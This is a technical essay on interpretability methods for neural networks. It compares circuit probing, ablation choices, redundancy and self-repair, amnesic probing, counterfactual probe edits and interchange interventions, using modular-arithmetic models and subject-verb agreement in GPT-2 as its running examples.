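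Suppose that a block only copies b to the last token, storing it as a position on several circles: for a few whole numbers k, one neuron outputs cos(2πkb/113) and another outputs sin(2πkb/113). This would be a natural way to store a number for addition modulo 113, because angles add in the same way. The cosines are equal for b and 113 − b, while the sines have opposite signs. If a mask removes the sine neurons, b and 113 − b produce the same output. These are the two square roots of b² modulo 113, so the partition score for b² is 100%. The mask created this partition. The intact block gives the two roots different outputs, and later blocks may use the sines and cosines together.

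The main objection to treating a partition score as proof of computation is that searching for a mask can create the function it appears to find. This objection applies to every method that searches for masks. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, point out that researchers have found masks that turn randomly initialised networks into high-performing ones. Nobody trained the weights of those networks, so selecting the mask must have created the function.

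Masks can also bring out abilities that a trained model doesn't show in normal use. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". When such a phrase described an indirect object instead ("gave the girl in the room a hat"), the model translated 47.0% of sentences correctly. With some of its weights masked out, it translated 91.4% correctly. When the phrase described the subject, the full model got none right and the masked model averaged 57.0%.

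Kumon and Yanaka take this to suggest that part of the trained model implements an algorithm for the new sentences. They may be right, and the rest of the model may interfere with that part. But they trained the masks on the same type of sentence they had withheld from the model, so the masks could also have learned part of the solution. For the subject phrases, the model as trained gave no correct answers that could be evidence of such an algorithm.

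Voita and Titov's way of counting gives a rough idea of how much information a mask can carry in circuit probing. The attention block of the arithmetic model has 512 neurons, so a mask carries at most 512 bits. An ordinary linear probe with 128 inputs and 113 outputs has 14,464 adjustable numbers and would carry far more, even at one bit each. But there are still many more masks (2⁵¹²) than ways to divide the 112 nonzero numbers into pairs (about 2³⁰⁰). Counting alone therefore can't rule out that some mask would produce any given pairing, so this has to be tested.

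### Searching an untrained network

The direct test is to run the same search on a network with random weights. Béna and Goodman did this and report that their masks performed substantially better on trained networks. But when they retrained the whole readout of a small network to identify handwritten digits, it performed excellently even on top of random, untrained recurrent weights. The readout's performance was informative about training only after they forced the information through a bottleneck of five neurons.

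In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) compared two kinds of probe on the language model BERT. Subnetwork probing trains a mask on BERT together with a classifier, while the ordinary probe leaves BERT intact and adds a hidden layer. Both probes had to tag parts of speech, determine which word depends on which (parsing), and recognise names. The table gives their scores out of 100 on the trained model, on a version with random weights but the trained word vectors, and on a fully random version.

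| Task | Probe | Trained model | Only word vectors trained | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech | Hidden layer | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parsing | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Parsing | Hidden layer | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names | Hidden layer | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the mask is better at finding what a model has learned and worse at learning a task by itself. The evidence supports the first claim well, but clearly supports the second only for names in the fully random model. For parts of speech, the mask scored slightly higher than the hidden layer on both random versions. The choice of baseline also matters. A score of 93.4 for parts of speech is 22 points above the fully random model but only 6 points above the one with trained word vectors, because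 most words usually have the same part of speech from one sentence to the next.

In the trained model, the masks kept weights concentrated in particular layers, lower ones for parts of speech and higher ones for names. In the model with a random encoder, the kept weights were spread evenly over all layers. An equally diffuse mask from a trained model is therefore a reason to suspect that the search created the partition by selecting weights, rather than finding a computation the model already performed.

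Lepori and colleagues report no separate test on an untrained network. Their results from different stages of training the a² + b model partly make up for this. The same search with the same labels found no clean partition early in training, when the weights were already changing but the model hadn't learned the task.

The GPT-2 experiments have no such history. The circuits for subject number scored well in most attention blocks of GPT-2 Small. Each attention block has 3,072 neurons, the variable has only two values, and the search used 2,000 labelled sentences. These conditions make it easy for a mask to score well. Without a baseline, we can't tell how much of those scores comes from training the model and how much from searching for the mask. The fairest baseline would probably keep the trained word vectors and randomise the blocks, because a noun's vector already indicates whether it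 is plural.

### Which numbers and values are held out?

Circuit probing uses held-out inputs to guard against a mask that memorises individual examples. In the arithmetic experiments, these inputs are new pairs (a, b) made from numbers that already appear in the training set. That set contains a third of all pairs, so each value of a appears in it with about 38 different values of b. A mask that had learned separately, for each number, which other numbers to group it with would pass the test. A high score therefore shows that the circuit's output for a given a stays nearly the same whatever b is, but not that the mask would group numbers whose labels were not in its training data.

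A stricter version would hold out whole squares. One could train the mask with labels for 47 of the 57 squares, then check whether inputs that share a held-out square, such as 2 and 111, produce matching outputs. This is possible because the classifier needs only a reference vector for each value, and one can draw references for the held-out squares after training. An ordinary probe couldn't be tested this way because it has no trained output for a held-out square. The held-out pairs should match if the block computes a², but not if the mask assembled the pairs one at a time.

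Kumon and Yanaka's results show why the usual held-out data isn't enough. They also evaluated their masks on sentences that weren't used to train the masks, but these were of the same new type as the training sentences. The test could therefore confirm that the masked model handled that type, but not that the original model did.

Using one reference vector per value also helps. As Lepori and colleagues note, the classifier is equivalent to a linear probe whose weights are the reference vectors. It has no adjustable parameters, so it can't repair a poor grouping. But the mask is applied before the classifier, so a grouping created by the mask will pass this test as easily as one the model has learned.

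### Why the search for b² did not come back empty

In the a² + b model, the circuit for b² scored 54.9%. An empty circuit would have scored about 2%, so the size penalty did not lead to an empty circuit here, as it did for a + b and a − b.

The difference comes from the loss. Two inputs with the same b also have the same b², so a circuit that only separates different values of b already meets half of the loss's requirements. If the circuit stores b and nothing else, the loss is about 3.42, more than 60% of the way from no grouping (4.03) to a perfect partition (3.05). The size penalty is tiny by comparison, so the search can lower the total loss by keeping a large circuit for a variable that the model doesn't compute.

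For a + b there is no such partial reward, because neither a nor b alone determines whether two inputs have the same sum. An empty circuit is therefore a useful warning for variables that combine several inputs. For a variable that depends on a single token, such as the number of one noun, the search can be expected to return something whether or not the model computes the variable. (In the a² + b model, removing the supposed circuit for b² destroyed the model's accuracy, so ablation would not have exposed the mistake either.)

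### Variables that the model does not need

The best safeguard in the work of Lepori and colleagues is the search for b², which is almost identical to the search for a². Both variables have 57 values and pair each number with its negative, the searches use the same block and training settings, and the model receives both inputs as tokens from the same vocabulary. If masks could easily build such a partition from stored numbers, for example by discarding sines, we would expect a high score for b² as well. The search for a² scored above 90%, but the search for b² stayed near the score for storing b.

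The mask's failure to group b with 113 − b is more informative than failure on a random pairing of the numbers would have been, because this grouping is a simple, regular pattern that should be easier for a mask to produce than an arbitrary one. The result concerns only one small model. The experiment with two related tasks supports the same conclusion, since circuit probing found no sign of a variable that the current task didn't need, while a nonlinear probe decoded it.

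In language, a variable that a model certainly doesn't use is much harder to name. Following Hewitt and Liang, one could assign half the nouns in the test sentences to each of two arbitrary classes, keeping the singular and plural forms of a noun together, and then search for a circuit that groups sentences by the class of the subject. These classes don't help GPT-2 predict text, but a mask could still learn them from the identity of the nouns. If the score came close to the score for subject number, a clean partition by number in that block would be weak evidence that the model computes number. If it stayed near 50%, the result for number would be much more convincing. To keep the mask from merely learning a list, the test sentences in both searches should contain nouns that were absent from its training.

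### When the search finds nothing

Failing to find a circuit is only weak evidence that none exists, so Lepori and colleagues warn against relying on circuit probing alone to assess social biases in deployed systems. A model might still use a person's gender, for example, even if the search found no circuit for it.

A search can miss a variable because a mask can keep or drop neurons but can't recombine them. Suppose the two neurons in the earlier block output n + t and n − t, instead of the number n and the type t. The block's outputs are then (2, 0) for "farmers", (0, 2) for "keys", (0, −2) for "farmer" and (−2, 0) for "key". With both neurons, "farmers" is as similar to "farmer" as to "keys". With the first neuron alone, "keys" and "farmer" both give 0, and with the second alone, "farmers" and "key" do. So no mask puts the two plural subjects in one tight group and the two singular ones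 in another. But the two outputs sum to 2n, so a linear probe or the next block could read the number perfectly.

The search also covers only one block and one token position at a time. If two attention blocks each supplied part of the evidence for a plural subject, their sum could determine the verb even though neither block's update formed clean groups. The model might also compute the subject's number at an earlier token than the one the researcher chose. Finally, the optimisation may fail, since training starts from a single setting of the mask and can end at a poor one.

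A score of 54.9% therefore does not rule out that the a² + b model computes b² in a form that no selection of neurons isolates. There are better reasons to think the model doesn't compute b². The task can be solved without it, and Lepori and colleagues found no causal role for b² at any stage of training when they swapped the values of variables inside the model.

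## What does removing the component show?

Removing a circuit, by inverting its mask, tests whether the model's behaviour depends on something the circuit does, which a partition score alone can't establish. The behaviour does depend on it if the removal does far more damage on held-out inputs than removing random sets of equally many neurons.

Lepori and colleagues use the ablation to answer a more specific, counterfactual question: how would the model's output change if it did not compute this variable in this block? This assumes that the circuit does nothing except compute the variable. They doubt that this is completely true, since single neurons often take part in several unrelated computations. They hope that the size penalty helps by keeping circuits small, but in the arithmetic model the circuits still filled half the block.

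The mask also covers weights that all token positions share, so inverting it removes the circuit at every position, even though the search was limited to one.

### Parts that many tasks need

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined whether circuits for one task matter for others. They studied five language models of up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each task they estimated which attention heads and MLP blocks mattered most, set them to zero and measured accuracy. Their random control removed equally many components of the same types from outside the circuit. They define

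necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

Most circuits were necessary by this measure. With one of the two methods for choosing components, necessity averaged 0.56, but removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the other tasks' circuits did. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components, 14 of them whole MLP blocks, belonged to all six circuits.

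Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. This makes the assumption behind circuit probing more plausible for sets of neurons than for whole heads and blocks. The support is only indirect because the clearest results of circuit probing come from neurons in attention blocks rather than MLPs.

In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), Park, Jeong and Kang set groups of about five to ten heads to zero in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing heads they had linked to reasoning lowered the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions lowered the score to zero. Someone judging only by the size of the effect would have mistaken the trivia heads for the mathematical ones.

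### What a random control rules out

A random control accounts for the damage that any removal of that size would do, but it does not show what the removed part was for. Removing the trivia heads, for example, would probably have hurt performance on mathematics much more than removing the same number of random heads.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, separated these two matters in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt contained four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to produce the fourth. Huang set each of the 144 heads to zero in turn and chose the five whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the right word. On new examples, removing one of these heads reduced the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which lowers the word's probability by about a third. The average reduction was 0.029 nats for random heads and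 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of five heads had as large an effect as the chosen five.

But removing the chosen heads also raised the loss by about 0.27 nats on addition problems, which GPT-2 Small never solved even with the heads intact. Their extra effect on copying, 0.139 nats, was larger than that of most random sets of heads, but not reliably so (p = 0.078). In a rerun with 500 examples, the extra effect shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The five heads clearly matter for the model's predictions, but there is no good evidence that they matter for copying in particular.

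The number of random sets also limits what a comparison can show. Huang computes p as (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of random sets and k is how many of them did at least as much damage as the chosen set. Lepori and colleagues used five random sets in their language experiments, so by this formula their p can't be lower than 1/6, and they would need at least 19 sets to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. A comparison with five sets is still persuasive, but only if removing the circuit does much more damage than removing any of them.

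A stricter control would remove the circuit that the same search returns for arbitrary noun classes. A mask trained on any labels may favour neurons whose outputs vary a lot, and removing those may do more damage than removing random neurons.

### Subject and verb in GPT-2 Small

The arithmetic models were small and their tasks fully known. To try the method on an ordinary language model, Lepori and colleagues used Marvin and Linzen's templates to generate the beginnings of English sentences. Each had a subject and one distractor, a second noun that could mislead the model, as in "the farmers that the taxi driver admires" or "the authors behind the assistants". They used 2,000 of these to train a mask for the subject's number (singular or plural) at the last token, and tested it on 1,000 others. They did this for every attention and MLP block.

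The model is correct on a sentence if it scores "is" above "are" after a singular subject, or "are" above "is" after a plural one. Random guessing would be correct half the time. This measure is useful here because damage that lowers both verbs' scores equally doesn't change which one is higher. In the arithmetic tasks, by contrast, any damage can lower accuracy by making the answer wrong.

They also tested each ablation on sentences with two distractors, as in "the books by the architects next to the executives". No mask had been trained on such sentences. If a circuit matters only for the constructions its mask was trained on, removing it should barely reduce performance on these sentences.

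Removing the circuit from the attention block in layer 6 (the seventh of twelve, since layers are numbered from 0) reduced accuracy the most. Accuracy fell substantially on both kinds of sentence, while removing the five random sets did no harm. No other block showed this pattern as strongly, although circuits in most attention blocks partitioned their outputs well by subject number. Across the blocks of GPT-2 Small, a good partition score was therefore a poor predictor of how much removing a circuit would reduce accuracy.

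The model's most likely next words suggest that removing the circuit made it favor verbs of the wrong number. After "The surgeons behind the dancer", the intact model had "were", "are" and "have" among its top 15 predictions. Without the circuit, "is" and "was" ranked above "were", and "are" was no longer in the top 15. After "The book from the executives", the predictions shifted from "was" and "is" to "were" and "are". Most other predictions stayed similar in kind, so the ablation had not ruined the model's predictions overall.

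After the removal, the verbs in both examples agreed with the nearer noun. Two examples are weak evidence, but we would expect this result if the circuit carries the subject's number and removing it leaves the nearer noun's influence intact. If so, accuracy could fall below 50%, because a model that always followed the nearer noun would get every sentence wrong in which the two nouns differ in number. Reporting accuracy on those sentences separately would test this better than an overall average.

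Lepori and colleagues also point to layer 6 because partition scores in the MLP blocks rise after it. Since an MLP block can use only information that has already reached its own token, they suggest that the information needed to decode subject number is present in the residual stream after layer 6 but not before. Their linear probes contradict this, because the probes can decode subject number early and their accuracy stays at ceiling through the rest of the network. A better explanation may be that the information arrives earlier, in a mixture that no selection of whole neurons can separate, and changes form around layer 6.

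### Pronouns and single nouns

The second experiment tested reflexive pronouns, which must agree with the noun they refer to. In "the mechanics thought the pilot hurt", the next word should be "himself" or "herself" rather than "themselves". Lepori and colleagues trained masks for whether that noun was singular or plural, then evaluated the model once with each singular pronoun. The model did better with "himself", which they attribute to gender bias. Removing the component from the attention block in layer 6 again caused the largest drop in performance, both on sentences with one distractor and on those with two. Random removals again did no harm.

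Both searches led to the same block, which makes it less likely that layer 6 stood out among the 24 blocks by luck. Within the block, however, the subject circuit and the pronoun circuit overlapped very little, which surprised Lepori and colleagues. The model may have two separate mechanisms for similar jobs, or it may have many neurons that encode grammatical number, from which each search picked a different sample. Running the subject search twice with different training sentences would show how much overlap to expect from a single mechanism. Removing the pronoun circuit and testing the verbs, then doing the reverse, would test for double dissociation.

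In a third experiment, Lepori and colleagues looked for where the model first computes that a noun is plural. They took sentences such as "the farmer near the parents", where the last word is the distractor, and trained a mask for the number of that word. They then removed the circuit the mask had found and tested whether the verb still agreed with the subject. If the circuit extracts number from nouns in general, removing it should damage the subject's number too, even though they trained no mask on the subject.

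In GPT-2 Small, removing the circuit from the MLP block in layer 0 reduced agreement nearly to chance, while random removals of equal size had little effect. The transfer from one noun to the other is good evidence that the circuit works on nouns generally, but weaker evidence that it is specific to number. A circuit that helped identify each noun, including its plural ending, would also pass this test. Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks were the components present in the circuits for every task.

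### No circuit in GPT-2 Medium

GPT-2 Medium has the same design and twice as many layers. The pronoun result largely carried over. Removing the circuit from the attention block in layer 7 hurt the model's performance on both singular pronouns, while random removals did not. The noun experiment also worked, with the main circuit in the MLP block of layer 1. Removing the circuit in layer 0 had a large effect too, but random removals also did more damage in that layer.

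For subject-verb agreement, the search did not find a circuit that the model needs. No removal lowered accuracy by much, though there were small drops at the attention block in layer 7 and at layer 18. Yet, as in the smaller model, most attention blocks had circuits that partitioned their outputs well by the subject's number. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly.

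That is plausible, but other explanations fit the result equally well. The masks may have created groupings that the intact model never uses, or the model may rely on neurons that the search left out. A model that chooses verbs correctly must get the subject's number from somewhere, so the failure mainly reflects the limits of the method.

### The circuit for b²

In the a² + b model, by contrast, the circuit for b² had a partition score of only 54.9%, yet removing it from the attention block destroyed the model's accuracy, just as removing the circuit for a² did. Someone who saw only the ablation results would conclude that the model computes both squares.

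This is probably because the task requires b, and the search for b² keeps neurons that distinguish one b from another. The ablation correctly shows that the model needs these neurons, and only the label "b²" is wrong. A random control would not have revealed the mistake, because if random removals had done less damage, the circuit would have looked even more like a real circuit for b².

Lepori and colleagues say that the result is not a problem for their method, because the low score already indicates that the circuit fails to compute b², and the effect of removing such a circuit is hard to predict. This explanation is reasonable for a score of 54.9%, but a score of 80% for subject number would be harder to interpret, since the circuit might compute number imperfectly or track something correlated with it.

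### Reading the two results together

The partition score is evidence about whether a circuit's label is right, and the ablation shows whether the model depends on the circuit. In the table below, a high score is one well above what a shortcut such as storing b would achieve, and a large effect is one well above the effect of removing random components.

| Partition score | Effect of removal | What it suggests | Example |
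|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | The model needs a circuit whose outputs group by the variable | Subject number, layer 6 of GPT-2 Small |
| High | Small | The grouping is unused, duplicated, compensated for or created by the mask | Subject number in GPT-2 Medium |
| Low | Large | The model needs the circuit for something else | b² in the a² + b model |
| Low | Small | No evidence for the variable in this block | a + b in the a² − b² model |

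The example in the last row is a special case because the search returned an empty circuit, so there was nothing to remove. If the circuit isn't empty, a low score and a small effect may also mean that the search failed.

Even together, a high score and a large effect from removing a circuit don't show that the model uses the intermediate variable. A circuit could group its outputs by subject number and also encode the noun's identity, and the model might use only the identity. Testing whether the model uses the variable requires an intervention that changes the variable's value and leaves the rest of the circuit's output unchanged.

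### Two copies of the same variable

A high score is hardest to interpret when removing the component has little effect, and redundancy is one reason. Suppose blocks A and B both compute the subject's number, and either alone is enough for the model to produce the right verb. Suppose also that the intact model has log-odds of 8, where log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's. The log-odds after a removal depend on whether later blocks add the two contributions or respond fully to either one.

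| Blocks removed | Accuracy | Log-odds if contributions add | Log-odds if either copy suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8 | 8 |
| A | 100% | 4 | 8 |
| B | 100% | 4 | 8 |
| A and B | 50% | 0 | 0 |

When two blocks do the same job, testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, although the model can't do the task without at least one of them. If their contributions add, removing either one halves the log-odds but leaves accuracy at 100%. Huang recommends log-probability over accuracy for this reason. GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so a head could lose much of its influence without changing the chosen word. If either block is sufficient on its own, no measure of the output will show their effect until someone removes both.

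*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, a 2026 study of attention heads, uses a design that can find such cases. It removes each of the 31 non-empty subsets of five selected heads and compares the joint effects with the sum of the single ones. In the example above, removing A and B together lowers accuracy by 50 points, while removing either alone has no effect. This 50-point difference indicates redundancy. The study also computes Shapley-style contributions, which average a head's effect over the possible orders of removal. In the example, A and B would each get 25 points.

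Each added component doubles the number of subsets, so testing every subset is feasible only when there are few components. GPT-2 Medium has 24 attention blocks, which form 276 pairs but nearly 17 million subsets. For subject-verb agreement, an obvious first step would be to remove the circuits in layers 7 and 18 together, since removing either one alone caused a small drop.

Redundancy within one block can also be a problem for circuit probing. Because the search penalises circuit size, it may drop a neuron that duplicates another, which leaves a copy of the variable outside the circuit. Inverting the mask then leaves that copy in the model, so the ablation has little effect. This can happen because the search selects neurons that are enough to produce the grouping, while the ablation tests whether the model can do without them.

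### Self-repair

A backup may also become active only after a component is removed. Suppose head A adds 3 to the log-odds of the right verb. A later head, B, adds nothing when A's contribution is present in the residual stream, but adds 2 when it is missing. Removing A then lowers the log-odds from 3 to 2, so A's measured effect is 1, although A supplied all 3 in the intact model. Interpretability researchers call this compensation self-repair.

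Repair can happen without a dedicated backup. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each block, so when an ablation removes one large contribution, the rescaling can enlarge the ones that remain, including other evidence for the same verb.

To distinguish self-repair from redundancy, one can record B's output before and after removing A. The output changes if B is a backup and stays the same if B is a redundant copy. One can also remove A while holding all later components at their original outputs. In the example, this lowers the log-odds by 3, to 0, so A contributes 3 in normal use. Ordinary ablation lowers them by only 1, which is what the model loses without A. The difference of 2 is the amount of repair.

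### What to put in the component's place

The size of the effect also depends on what replaces the component's output: zero (zero ablation), its average (mean ablation) or its output on another random input (resample ablation). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) adds a fourth method, optimal ablation, which substitutes the constant that harms the model's performance least on average, found by gradient descent.

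Replacing a component's output can do two kinds of damage. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. *Spoofing* occurs when the replacement distorts what later blocks compute, either because it looks like the output for a different input or because it conflicts with everything else the model has computed.

For example, suppose singular and plural subjects are equally common, and a neuron outputs 5 for a plural subject and 3 for a singular one. Later blocks turn its output u into log-odds of 4(u − 4) in favour of "are". We can measure the loss as the average negative log-probability of the right verb.

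| Replacement | Accuracy | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.02 |
| Zero | 50% | 8.00 |
| Random other sentence | 50% | 2.02 |
| Mean (4) | 50% | 0.69 |
| Best constant (4) | 50% | 0.69 |

Someone who knows only that singular and plural subjects are equally common can achieve a loss of 0.69 by giving each verb a probability of one half, so any loss above that comes from spoofing. Zero affects later blocks the way an extremely singular subject would, so the model gives "is" a high probability every time. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because it is 50% under all four replacements. Reporting accuracy separately for singular and plural subjects would show it, since after zero ablation the model gets every singular sentence right and every plural one wrong.

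The mean is not always the best constant. If three quarters of the subjects were plural, the mean would be 4.5 and the best constant about 4.27.

Li and Janson prove that replacing a component's output with a value chosen independently of the input never does less damage than replacing it with the best constant. The loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the constants it can take, and none of those is lower than the loss from the best constant. All these replacements delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond the best constant's to spoofing.

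The excess was large for GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". For the median head or MLP block, the effect of optimal ablation was 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of that of resampling and 33.0% of that of mean ablation. The ranking of components by importance also depended on the method. The standard for comparison was the effect of replacing each component's output with its value on the same sentence with other names. The rank correlation with this standard was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and for resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

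This matters for circuit probing, because inverting the mask is a form of zero ablation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) repeats a warning from earlier work that zeros can lie outside the range of a model's normal activations and break the model even when the removed part is unimportant. Grammatical number carries a more specific risk. If a model marks plural and represents singular as the absence of that mark, as Solinsky and Pakhomov suggested for Pythia-70M, zero would mean "singular". In the two examples from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, one set of verbs shifted towards singular and the other towards plural, so the ablation there did more than turn every subject singular.

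Recent papers differ on how much the choice of replacement matters. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn, based on an earlier study by Miller and colleagues, that changing the replacement can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. Their software reports several checks instead of one score.

Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops under the two ablation methods had a correlation of 0.97. Average necessity rose only from 0.56 to 0.59 with one way of choosing components and from 0.11 to 0.14 with the other. For circuits of neurons, which are closer to the circuits in circuit probing, the correlations were lower, at 0.86 and 0.80.

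These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Li and Subramani measured accuracy after removing whole circuits, while Li and Janson measured a loss after removing single components. In the example with the number neuron, accuracy is the same under every replacement, but the loss varies more than tenfold. Changing the method may therefore alter conclusions about how much a circuit matters, or which of two components matters more, without altering the conclusion that the circuit matters at all.

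Where the replacement happens can matter even more than its value. Huang found that an existing program meant to remove single attention heads set a slice of the block's final update to zero. By that stage the output matrix has already mixed all twelve heads, so the program removed a little of each. The correct method sets the head's output to zero before the mixing. The two methods' estimates of head importance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Circuit probing masks columns on both sides of the mixing step, so a circuit can include parts of several heads, and removing it is not equivalent to removing any particular set of heads.

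## What can be learned by erasing or replacing the variable instead?

Removing a circuit deletes everything its neurons carry, but other interventions target the variable more directly. Researchers can erase the information about the variable and keep the rest of the vector, edit the vector until a probe reads a different value, or swap in the value from another input. Lepori and colleagues tried all of these on their arithmetic models, and swapping gave by far the clearest results.

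### Erasing what a linear probe can read

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether the model's behaviour changes once a linear probe can no longer read the variable. To erase the variable, Lepori and colleagues used a separate method, LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. LEACE applies a linear map and a constant shift to the vectors, changing them as little as possible while making their average the same for every value of the variable. No linear classifier can then use the vector to predict the variable better than it could by ignoring the vector.

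Lepori and colleagues used LEACE to erase variables from the residual stream at the last token, then measured test accuracy with the edited vectors in place. In the model trained on a² − b² modulo 113, erasing either a² or −b² after the attention block reduced accuracy to 1.8%. Erasing a + b there reduced it to 35.3%, and erasing a − b reduced it to 35.2%. After the MLP block, erasing −b², a + b or a − b left accuracy above 99%, presumably because the model had already combined the squares into an answer.

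They call this weak support for the squares. The 35% is hard to explain, because a linear probe can't read a + b from this model, so there should have been nothing to erase. The number of values may explain it. The averages for 113 values can differ in up to 112 directions, and the residual stream has only 128 dimensions. Each average comes from about 45 test inputs, so the averages will differ a little by chance, and LEACE can remove chance differences along with real ones. The squares have only 57 values, so erasing them removes at most 56 directions, yet it did more damage. If this explanation is right, the comparison favours the squares more than the raw accuracies suggest.

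Amnesic probing fails worse on the model trained on a² + b. Erasing a² brought test accuracy close to zero at every stage of training, even early on, when the block did not yet group its outputs by a². Erasing b², which the task never needs, also lowered accuracy throughout, although the effect was much smaller by the end of training, so someone relying on amnesic probing would conclude that the model uses b².

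Lepori and colleagues explain that a linear probe can read the square of a number from the number's identity, so erasing the square means destroying the input. The model needs b, so it fails without it. Suppose a component stores only which number it received, as a list of zeros with a single 1. Apart from a constant, erasing the square changes its output for 2 to +½ at entry 2 and −½ at entry 111, and its output for 111 to the reverse. Strictly speaking, the number survives, because the signs still distinguish 2 from 111. But the outputs have lost half their spread, and no later block has learned to read numbers in that form.

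This might also explain why erasing b² did less harm late in training. If the trained model stores b as sines and cosines, erasing b² would delete only the cosines, which b and 113 − b share, and a later block could perhaps still use the sines.

### Editing a vector until the probe changes its answer

Tucker, Qian and Levy proposed counterfactual embeddings in 2021 to test whether the information a probe reads influences the model. The researcher trains a probe, freezes it, and takes a vector from which it reads, say, a² = 4. Gradient descent then adjusts the vector until the probe reads a² = 9. If the model uses the same information, putting the edited vector back into the model should produce the answer for a² = 9.

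In the a² − b² model, the linear probes detected the new value in the edited vectors every time, for all four variables. But the model gave the intended answer only about 1% of the time, no better than guessing. All the other evidence indicates that the model computes a² and −b², although this result alone would suggest that it doesn't. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the edited vectors are adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to make a classifier err and need not resemble anything with the new value.

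The result for a + b strongly supports their conclusion. The linear probe for a + b had an accuracy of 0%, yet the procedure still changed its reading in 100% of cases, so changing a probe's reading evidently doesn't require information about the variable.

An edit can flip a probe's output while barely changing the value that later blocks use. Suppose a vector is (1, 0.1) for a plural subject and (−1, −0.1) for a singular one, and later blocks use only the first entry. A probe that adds the first entry to ten times the second gives a score of 2 for plural and −2 for singular. The shortest edit that takes the score from 2 to −2 changes (1, 0.1) to about (0.96, −0.30). The probe now classifies the subject as singular, but later blocks still receive nearly the same plural value, 0.96 instead of 1.

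Lepori and colleagues repeated the test with nonlinear probes on a model trained on two tasks. After the edits, the model kept its original answer only about 2% of the time, even when the edited variable was irrelevant to the task, and it rarely switched to the intended answer. The method therefore gave no evidence for or against any variable in these experiments.

### Swapping in a value from another input

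An interchange intervention takes the variable's new value from another real input. Suppose the *base* input to the a² − b² model is a = 5, b = 3, which gives 25 − 9 = 16, and the *source* input is a = 2, b = 10, which gives 4 − 100 = −96, or 17 modulo 113. The researcher runs the model on the base input but replaces what it stores about a² with what it stores about a² on the source input. If the model subtracts squares, it should now answer 4 − 9 = −5, or 108 modulo 113, which neither input normally gives. For a model that multiplies a + b by a − b, the researcher would instead swap in the source's a + b and expect 12 × 2 = 24.

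It can be hard to know which part of the vector to swap. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes how distributed alignment search (DAS), developed by Geiger and colleagues, handles this. DAS learns a rotation of the model's vector and assigns the variable to k entries of the rotated vector, so it doesn't have to assume that the variable sits in particular neurons. The researcher rotates the base and source vectors, copies those k entries from source to base, rotates back and lets the model continue. Training adjusts the rotation until the model's answers match those the hypothesised algorithm predicts. The model's own weights stay frozen, as they do in the version described in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025). *Boundless* DAS, the variant that Lepori and colleagues used, also learns k.

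A rotation can separate variables that a mask over neurons can't. The two neurons in the earlier block output n + t and n − t, where n is the subject's number and t its type. The block's output is (2, 0) for "farmers" and (−2, 0) for "key". After a rotation by 45 degrees, one entry depends only on n and the other only on t. Copying the first entry from "key" into "farmers" and rotating back gives (0, −2), which is the block's output for "farmer".

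The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new base–source pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer. The table compares this method with the other two when all three are applied after the attention block of the a² − b² model.

| Variable | Accuracy after erasure | Intended answer after fooling the linear probe | Intended answer after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 1.8% | 1% | 98% |
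| −b² | 1.8% | 1% | 99% |
| a + b | 35.3% | 1% | 1% |
| a − b | 35.2% | 1% | 1% |

After the MLP block, the swap worked only 2% of the time for each variable. In the a² + b model, the swap became steadily more effective for a² as training progressed and never worked for b², so it avoided the wrong result that both erasure and circuit removal gave.

The swap gives much stronger evidence than an ablation can, because many kinds of damage would make the model worse. A damaged model would give the one answer out of 113 that we predict for the swap only about 0.9% of the time. To produce that answer, the model has to take a² from the source, keep b² from the base and combine them as usual.

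### What the swap costs

Predicting what the new answer should be requires an algorithm that computes the answer from the variable. Lepori and colleagues point out that DAS requires a complete causal model of the task, including every intermediate variable and how they interact, and that nobody can write such a model for predicting the next word of arbitrary text. Circuit probing needs only a label for each input.

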